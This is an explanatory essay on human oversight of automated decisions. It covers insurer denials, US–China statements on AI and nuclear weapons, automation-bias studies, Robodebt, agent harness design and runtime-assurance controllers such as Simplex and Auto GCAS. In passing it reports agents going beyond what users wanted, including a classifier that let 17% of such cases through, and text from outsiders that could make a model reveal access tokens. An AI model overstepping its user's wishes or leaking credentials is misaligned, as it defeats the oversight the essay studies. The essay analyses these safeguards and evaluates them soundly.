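A doctor can sign a denial without reviewing the claim. The year before the law passed, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), that the insurer's doctors had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared each diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and flagged the mismatches, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna replied that these reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. No physician can consider a patient's history in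 1.2 seconds, so the same practice would break SB 1120 if it involved medical necessity. But the law sets no minimum time, and an insurer's log would show a physician's name on every denial whether or not the physician had considered the patient's history.

### Nuclear and military decisions

The US defence authorisation act for 2025 declared it national policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy carries no penalty. For other weapons, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

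The United States and China have one specific commitment in writing. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, the White House said both leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). The commitment did not require either country to change its plans, and it includes no way of checking compliance.

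ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel lets them talk after something has gone wrong, but it does not reserve any decision for a person.

The broader claim about military decisions has only been made in speech. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was the more general one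 that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", with no mention of military decisions.

Bessent's wording also varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he referred first to "any" military decisions, then to "major military actions", and later to launching a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target in an operation that a general has ordered would satisfy the last version and violate the first. "Involved" is vague too, since a person who watches a screen is involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Definitions have caused trouble before. China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but it counts only weapons that have no human oversight and that nobody can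 shut off. According to Breaking Defense, that definition excludes the vast majority of systems any military might build.

### Do these reasons match the engineering ones?

The reasons for these reservations overlap only partly with the reasons for replacing a model with a fixed rule.

| Reason for requiring a person | Where it applies | Would a fixed rule be enough? | Would a more accurate model be enough? |
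|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Article 22 | No | No |
| Contestability | Article 22, right to contest | Partly, since code can name the condition that failed | No |
| Accountability | SB 1120, nuclear weapons | No | No |
| Fear of error | Two-person check, SB 1120, nuclear weapons | If it makes fewer errors than a person | If it makes fewer errors than a person |

Fear of error is the only strictly engineering reason to reserve a decision for a person. It holds for as long as the person makes fewer harmful mistakes than the alternatives, which can be measured. A nuclear launch is the clearest case because its effects are severe and permanent, and wrongly firing is usually far more harmful than wrongly waiting.

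The dignity argument for reserving a decision for a person doesn't depend on error rates. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, describes the article as protecting people from becoming the mere object of a machine decision. On that view, an applicant loses something when a program refuses them a loan, even if the program is perfectly accurate. One reply is that 1.2 seconds of a doctor's attention doesn't treat anyone with much dignity either, and that a program that names the failed condition may show the applicant more respect. Contestability is easier to defend, because a person who hears an objection can notice that the rule itself doesn't fit the case, which a program that only applies the rule can't do.

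Accountability requires someone who can answer for the decision, and a physician can do so because they can lose their licence. But holding physicians answerable for denials they had no time to read makes them the "moral crumple zone" that Tomašev and colleagues warn about. The accountability argument therefore also depends on whether the person can really control the outcome.

### Does the person catch the machine's mistakes?

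The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people struggle to supervise automated systems. In industrial plants and aircraft, designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. But even a motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, and the skills needed to take over gradually fade without practice. If a computer has taken over a decision because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, the operator can't check the decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

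"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) concludes that the most reliable automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The same applies to an agent that makes one mistake in every thousand actions. Its reviewer sees 999 sound proposals for every bad one and gets used to approving them.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid on the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

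These were students, but experts are also susceptible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
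| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions includes any help the right ones gave. Even so, the most experienced group, the kind of people a law would require as overseers, got fewer than half of the cases right when the machine was wrong.

A second overseer may not help much. If each of two people wrongly confirms 10% of false face matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If the second person tends to make the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays close to 10%. Skitka and colleagues tested pairs in a follow-up, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), and found them as likely as individuals to miss what the aid missed and to follow its wrong advice. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss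 what the aid missed. The pairs worked together as a crew, however, while the AI Act requires separate verification, which matters more than having two people.

By default, Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code asks the user before it edits files or runs most commands. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 previous sessions.

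The 93% approval rate is possible with or without approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are too many, although it is often taken as proof of it. If 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a user who approves 930 may have refused all five or none of them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the task as a whole. To find out whether approval protects anyone, a company would have to plant harmful requests and count how many of them users refuse. The 93% rate does show that most requests take up users' attention without changing what the agent does.

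### Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make matters worse. An agency can introduce a faulty algorithm, point to the official who has the last word, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review both.

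The evidence on automation bias supports the first half of his argument, and so does a large review. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. So an overseer can improve the outcome if they know more than the machine, but will tend to make it worse if they know less.

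People don't follow every wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which gave them grounds to disagree.

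Green's remedy fits this mixed evidence better than requiring or rejecting human oversight in general, because it makes each agency test its own arrangement. Article 14 could also come to require such testing, though Cigna's doctors would have passed a simple checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from checklists of that kind to costly experiments on whether the oversight is effective.

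### Asking less often, and asking better

The first improvement is to ask people fewer questions. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach, cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. Most actions inside the sandbox can't do serious harm, so nobody needs to approve them. If a user has an hour a day for 100 requests, cutting them to 16 raises the time available for each from 36 seconds to nearly four minutes.

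Another way to reduce the number of requests that reach a person is to let a second model answer the routine ones. Anthropic's auto mode works like this, and its classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A careful person would let through fewer, though a tired one may well do worse than the classifier. But when the law requires a person for the sake of dignity or accountability, a second model can't provide either, so this approach suits shell commands better than loan refusals.

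The requests that remain should go to someone who can see evidence that doesn't come from the agent. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a summary described a missing security approval as a formality. A manager who read only that summary before signing would be in the same position as the model that acted on it. The request should instead show the exact action, including its amount and recipient, and the supporting records, which code should copy directly from the database. For a refund on health grounds, the request should show the customer's own words and the insurance terms before any recommendation.

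When the person sees the AI's advice also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of presenting it. People followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when it appeared at once with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, so a company that goes by user satisfaction will tend to remove them. Deciding first has another drawback. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own view before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether or not the AI was right.

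Reviewers also need time, and code can guarantee it. A system can hold an irreversible action until someone answers, and treat silence as a refusal. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives the customer time without requiring an answer. When waiting is harmful, as with the urgent medicine, it isn't safe to treat silence as a refusal, so the system has to call a second person after a set number of minutes.

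Finally, the reviewer has to be free to say no. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says overseers need enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to recognise that something is wrong. Formal authority is not enough if refusing hurts the reviewer's career. In 2023, Ross and Herman of the news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and did not decide coverage, but an employee with that target could hardly depart from the prediction, whatever the patient needed.

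An airline could test its reviewers at little cost by mixing a few invented cases into the refunds they check. Each would contain a known error, such as a fare that doesn't match the booking, and the airline would record how many errors the staff catch and how long they take. If they approve most of the planted errors, the airline should change the design or stop counting their approval as a safeguard. It should not judge reviewers by how often they agree with the agent, because someone who approves every case without reading it would score well.

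## When does a model decide as well as the rules, or better?

An airline that plants errors to test its reviewers can run the same cases through its coded rules and through a model working alone. If the model makes as few harmful errors as the rules, or fewer, the main reason for using the rules no longer holds.

### Easy documents and small models

Handschuh and colleagues developed a rule engine themselves, which lends some weight to their report that a model alone did at least as well as their hybrid in some tests. These tests include conversations with fewer than 64 questions and a review of five clear documents, in which the model alone reached the right decision in all 12 runs. In that review, it cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the hybrid, and took a third of the time.

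All 12 runs used the same easy case, so they are a poor guide to harder files. Even on that case, a model that errs 20% of the time would have about a 7% chance of getting 12 in a row right. The saving is also tiny, at $44 over 10,000 reviews. Leaving out the rules may still be sensible, because nobody has to write and maintain them. On easy cases, the hybrid adds a proof and a list of missing evidence, which are worth paying for if someone is likely to contest the decision.

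Hybrids don't reliably save money in long conversations either. A model that runs the whole conversation receives the same long prompt at every turn, but providers charge less for repeated input. With that discount, the two designs cost about the same at 64 and 96 questions.

A rule can also throw away correct answers. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 60% when it extracted values from documents by itself, but only 45% in a hybrid that accepted a value only if the model supplied a verbatim quote. The model had often found the right value but misquoted the sentence around it. Small models may do better if they don't have to copy text. In one hackathon entry, a model of the same size cited line numbers instead of quoting, and code checked them. It got all 14 cases right, though the developers had set no cases aside for a final test.

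### Experts against formulas

Psychologists were comparing informal judgement with fixed procedures long before language models existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl asked whether an expert who informally weighs information about a person predicts better than a formula given the same information. About 20 comparisons existed at the time. By 1996 there were 136, and in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl found the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert.

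*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the formulas' average advantage over experts at only about 10%. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the experts. So in roughly half the studies, neither side was clearly better. But a formula that only matches an expert is usually much cheaper.

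The formula can be simple. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that adding up the relevant scores with equal weights often predicted better than experts did. He argued that experts are good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts would sometimes do best to rely on a formula that a clever eight-year-old could work out, rather than on their own judgment.

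Meehl also described the standard exception. A formula predicts a man will go to the cinema, but the expert knows he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, so the expert should overrule it. The encyclopedia entry *Paul E. Meehl* explains that Meehl thought clinicians rarely have a fact this certain and decisive, and so should rarely overrule a valid formula.

If a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, overruling it helps only in cases where it is wrong more than half the time. An expert therefore has to pick out cases where the formula's error rate is more than five times its usual 10%. An expert who overrules the formula whenever a case feels unusual will probably make the results worse.

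### How much of this applies to language models?

The 136 studies compared formulas with people, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. They also don't show that handwritten rules are better than trained ones, because many of the formulas took their weights from past cases. The research supports combining the same facts in the same way every time and checking the results against what happened. A language model is also a computation, but it combines the facts in a file much as a clinician does, and its answer can change with the wording.

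Most of the airline's decisions aren't predictions. Whether a customer booked within the last 24 hours follows from the record, and correct code will always get it right. The research applies to predictions, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. For those, a designer can use a handwritten rule, a language model, or a small statistical formula fitted to past payments. Given the record of such formulas against experts, the formula is worth trying first.

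Language models change the broken-leg problem because they can check every message for facts the rule doesn't take into account. Suppose a customer asks to cancel 26 hours after booking and mentions that the airline's website was down the whole previous evening. Her request fails under the 24-hour rule, but a model can flag the outage and staff can confirm it in a log.

But an outage is a good reason to make an exception only because someone can check it. If a model accepted every sympathetic story as grounds for an exception, dishonest customers would invent stories and the model would soon do worse than the rule. The model should therefore be able to send such cases to staff, but not to overrule the refusal.

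### Robodebt

Staff can make an exception when a rule doesn't fit one customer's case, but the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a rule that didn't fit hundreds of thousands of people. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business, and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office's figures covered the whole year, so the scheme relied heavily on averaging. With Y as the year's earnings, it assumed that the person had earned

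Y / 26

in every fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported while on benefits, the system calculated a debt.

Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. A student works for half the year at $1,000 a fortnight. She then stops work to study, correctly reports no income, and receives the full $500 for 13 fortnights. The formula averages her $13,000 in earnings over the whole year, which comes to $500 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be $300. The system therefore bills her $200 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $2,600 in total, although she owes nothing.

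Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices later gave evidence.

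The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that averaging, as the scheme used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. Its report made 57 recommendations and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a line Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

The formula gave the same answer every time and anyone could inspect it, as engineers want from a fixed rule. But inspection didn't help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the government carried on with the scheme even as numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging. Code makes an error easier to find and to correct everywhere at once, but the people in charge still have to want to correct it.

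A language model would not necessarily have done better. It might have noticed that the student claimed benefits only after she stopped working. But the system needed her earnings for each fortnight, which nobody can work out from an annual total, and a model instructed to average that total would have produced the same debts. Robodebt is therefore only weak evidence for using models, but it is strong evidence against applying a rule to hundreds of thousands of people before comparing its results with the right answers. The formulas in Meehl's research had passed that kind of test. A few hundred old cases with complete payslips would have been enough to reveal Robodebt's problem.

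### Is the script only for beginners?

A rule can also start out useful and later get in the way. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* compares today's agents to interns, who begin with a script and get more freedom as they prove reliable. The company expects its scripts to loosen in the same way.

Salesforce's own example is a support agent that had started recommending competitors' software to customers. The company responded with a rule never to mention another company's product, but then the agent couldn't help customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Salesforce replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee, and reports that this worked, without giving figures. The rule was clearly too broad. But the episode isn't evidence that an agent earns more discretion with experience, as an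 intern does, because Salesforce changed the agent's instructions without waiting for it to prove itself.

AI companies have better evidence, because they can keep the surrounding program, often called a harness, and swap in a newer model. In March 2026, Anthropic described how it simplified a harness that builds whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle, so the harness stopped it, cleared its input and started a fresh agent with a handoff note. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and Anthropic removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also removed the requirement to build one feature at a time, and the model worked coherently for more than two hours without it.

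The engineer kept two other parts, a separate planning agent and a separate evaluating agent. Without the planning agent, the model built applications with fewer features. The evaluating agent still found serious gaps, such as a recording button in a music program that recorded nothing. The engineer had first cut many parts at once, but the result didn't match the original harness, and it was unclear which parts mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. These findings come from one engineer's assessment of a few applications.

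Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when the model could write code to filter its tools' output instead of receiving all of it. In July, the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models. For example, it replaced a strict limit on comments in code with an instruction to match the surrounding code. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the removal caused no measurable loss on its coding tests.

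OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests and cut the amount of text processed by 41–66%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives the likely reason: old prompts spell out steps that earlier models needed help with.

Both companies sell the models they praise. They also mostly removed written advice, which doesn't bind a model as code does. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) provides an independent test of code that runs the process. Agents had 24 hours to build machine-learning systems for past data-science competitions. In four published harnesses, code organised the search for a good solution, for example as a tree of attempts. The paper's own agent was a single session with a command line, a few simple tools and a prompt to keep going.

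With the open model GLM 5.2, the plain session earned a medal in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four harnesses. No harness significantly beat the plain session with any of the strongest models. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one harness was ahead on average, though the difference could be due to chance. Brilliantov and colleagues may have tuned their own agent more carefully than its rivals, as they acknowledge. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that code should generally run the process.

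Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, found the opposite in puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover. An agent designed for these games beat a general one that used the same model. Rodionov then took one small decision away from the general agent's model by having code restart the game whenever it was over. The model's instructions already included this convention, yet moving it into code closed roughly 34–60% of the gap between the two agents. The newest model in the study was GPT-5.6, and later ones may need less help. The games are deliberately unfamiliar, while building machine-learning systems is close to the programming that companies train models to do, so fixed steps will probably become unnecessary in familiar work first.

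### Limits that stay when the model improves

The same companies that remove steps are keeping other restrictions, and in one case tightened them.

| Part of the system | Why it was needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start when the input fills up | Sonnet 4.5 finished too early | Removed with Opus 4.5 |
| One feature at a time | Models lost track of long tasks | Removed with Opus 4.6 |
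| Separate evaluator | The model overlooked its own gaps | Kept for hard tasks, once at the end |
| User confirmation | Some actions are hard to reverse | Still recommended |
| Passwords and access tokens out of reach | An outsider's text could make the model reveal them | Added, partly because models are getting smarter |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. In an early version, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same place as the access tokens. Anthropic moved the tokens out of reach, so when Claude needs an outside service, a separate program fetches the token and makes the call. The more obvious fix was to limit what each token allowed, but that relies on guessing what Claude can't do with a limited token. That guess gets worse as Claude improves, which makes keeping the tokens out of reach more valuable.

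OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* similarly advises developers to let the model do reversible work without asking, but not clearly destructive or irreversible actions. But the suggested wording goes into the prompt, so an action that must never happen still needs a limit in code.

Ordinary tests can show that a step has become unnecessary, because the weakness it makes up for would appear in ordinary work, but they can't show this for a limit meant to prevent rare disasters. If a model completes n tasks without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 300 clean runs, that is 1%, or up to 2,000 disasters a year for a company with 200,000 requests a year. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs. Even that many would be weak evidence of safety against attackers, because an attacker looks for the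 case that nobody tested.

A fixed order of questions in an emergency call helps a model that tends to skip questions, and it also protects the rare caller whose only danger sign comes up in the question the model would have skipped. Before removing a step like this, a company should test the new model on many planted cases like that caller's.

Limits can go out of date too, particularly if they block ordinary requests. As models improve, a rule that wrongly refuses 5% of requests is soon worth keeping only if the errors it prevents are expensive. But a limit that wrongly stops one request in 10,000, at a cost of $10 each time, and lowers the rate of harmful errors from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth keeping if each error costs more than $1. The airline's daily cap on refunds for a relative's illness is a limit of this kind. It stops nothing on most days, so the airline would have little reason to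 remove it even if the model improved.

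## How do aircraft, cars and trading systems limit a controller nobody has verified?

The airline's daily cap on refunds works whatever the model's reasons for paying. Engineers have long used similar limits for machines. They call whatever steers a machine its controller, whether a pilot or a program. Verifying a controller means establishing, by proof or thorough testing, that it meets its requirements. This is impossible for people and for some complex programs. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) includes the example of a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine. The pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

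### A simple controller behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a general solution in 2001, under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". He illustrates it with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow, verified one. The fast program may rearrange the list but can't add, change or delete items. When it finishes, verified code checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the fast program misses a deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

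Checking a sorted list is easy, but code often can't tell whether a steering command is the right one. It can still work out whether the machine would remain controllable after the command. Sha's design for this, called Simplex, has three parts:

- The advanced controller does the work, and nobody has to trust it.
- The simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it can keep the machine safe.
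- The switch examines each command from the advanced controller. If the simple controller could still recover afterwards, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary software uses the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. When the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary software can keep it stable.

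### Why the switch has to act early

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it breaks no limit at that moment, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable because no driver could stop it in time. A switch that waited until the car reached the limit would act at the moment of impact.

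For a car at distance d from a wall, with speed v and brakes that slow it by b, the stopping distance is v²/2b. The recoverable set is therefore

R = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/2b}.

At each step, the switch predicts where the proposed command would take the car and allows the command only if the new state is in R. Suppose b is 5 m/s² and the car is 41 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s. It needs 40 metres to stop. The advanced controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The car would then be 39.0 metres from the wall at 20.3 m/s and would need 41.2 metres to stop, so the switch rejects the command and brakes. If the car had been 45 metres from the wall, the switch would have allowed the same command, because the car would have had 43.0 metres left.

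An accepted command always leads to a recoverable state, and so does braking from a recoverable state. A car that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the advanced controller outputs. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, this means the safety proof gets no harder when the advanced controller becomes more complex, and nobody has to repeat the proof when a new version of the controller is installed.

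The proof assumes that the brakes achieve 5 m/s², which they may not on a wet road. The switch and the simple controller must also run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that a fault in the operating system can crash either of them, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

Finding R is easy for a car approaching a wall but hard for an aircraft. Engineers can calculate R in advance, but for complex machines the result is often much smaller than the true region, so the switch intervenes needlessly. The switch can instead simulate the recovery during operation, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the way engineers describe the recoverable region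 limits how good the switch can be.

### Aircraft that take over from the pilot

Aerospace engineers call this approach runtime assurance, because the check runs while the machine is operating. The US Air Force has used one such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. The unverified controller is the pilot. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled until its wings were level and then pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. When that path comes too close to the terrain on a digital map, the system flies this recovery manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

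In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system's main requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. It makes sense to put preventing collisions last because pilots can turn the system off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. A false alarm could therefore leave them without protection from then on. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From their timing,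 engineers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to begin a successful pull-up.

The system also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and when equipment it relies on has failed. If it acted on faulty navigation data, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) gives the Air Force's 2022 count as 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Counting a save means judging what the pilot would have done without the system. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that Lockheed Martin's developers considered only one of the three F-22 incidents a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. Even the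 lower total is impressive, since flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had been the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots.

Other fleets are now getting similar systems. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes one that was due to enter service on older F/A-18 Hornets from early 2026. Testers used 16 of its 64 test flights to check that it didn't activate when it shouldn't. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will also begin fitting Auto GCAS to its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

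An abrupt takeover suits an unconscious pilot, but it would disrupt a pilot who is deliberately flying close to a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, therefore blend the two commands. If p is the pilot's command and s the command of the recovery manoeuvre, the aircraft receives roughly

(1 − λ)p + λs.

Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the aircraft approaches the edge of the recoverable set, λ rises towards 1.

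Singletary and colleagues tested their system on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, g-force and location. The aircraft stayed within every limit, even when the pilot tried to break one. But 14 successes alone would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 20%, so most of the confidence has to come from the mathematical proof and from evidence that the aircraft model it uses is accurate. The researchers intend the system for AI pilots too, though a human flew these tests.

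### Shields for programs that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. A robot trained this way may have to fall down the stairs before it learns to avoid falling. Developers can penalize dangerous actions, but Hobbs and colleagues note that such penalties are hard to weigh against other rewards and don't guarantee safety.

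Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a stricter method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A developer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. An algorithm then builds a shield, a program that keeps the learner from violating the requirement.

Suppose a warehouse robot must never run out of power, and each 10 metres of driving uses 1% of its battery. It is 300 metres from its charger with 32% left, and its controller selects a move that would take it 20 metres farther away. The robot would then have 30% left but need 32% to get back, so the shield blocks the move. This check doesn't depend on why the controller selected the move or how its learning algorithm works.

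The shield does need an accurate figure for how much power driving uses. If a heavy load doubles the robot's power use and the figure doesn't reflect that, the shield will let the robot go too far. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that someone must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. In their experiments, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and usually better. But the researchers were able to build such a model for those tasks, so the result may not hold in settings that are harder to model.

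*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies Sha's design to machines that follow a planned path. The advanced controller can be trained by reinforcement learning, and a traditional controller takes over when the switch detects an unsafe action.

### How far behind should a self-driving car stay?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for avoiding collisions with other vehicles, whose drivers may do something unexpected. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more about turning safety into conditions a computer can check than about how to drive. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a collision, but they can't prevent another driver from hitting it.

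For a car following another in the same lane, the rule sets a minimum distance. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula, here with simpler symbols:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B.

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B. The car behind accelerates at its maximum rate a throughout the response time, then brakes at only b, the least braking it can be relied on to deliver. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

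If both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the car behind covers 12.5 + 0.4 = 12.9 metres during the response time and reaches 26.5 m/s. It then needs 87.8 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 39.1 metres. The minimum distance between them is therefore 12.9 + 87.8 − 39.1, or about 62 metres.

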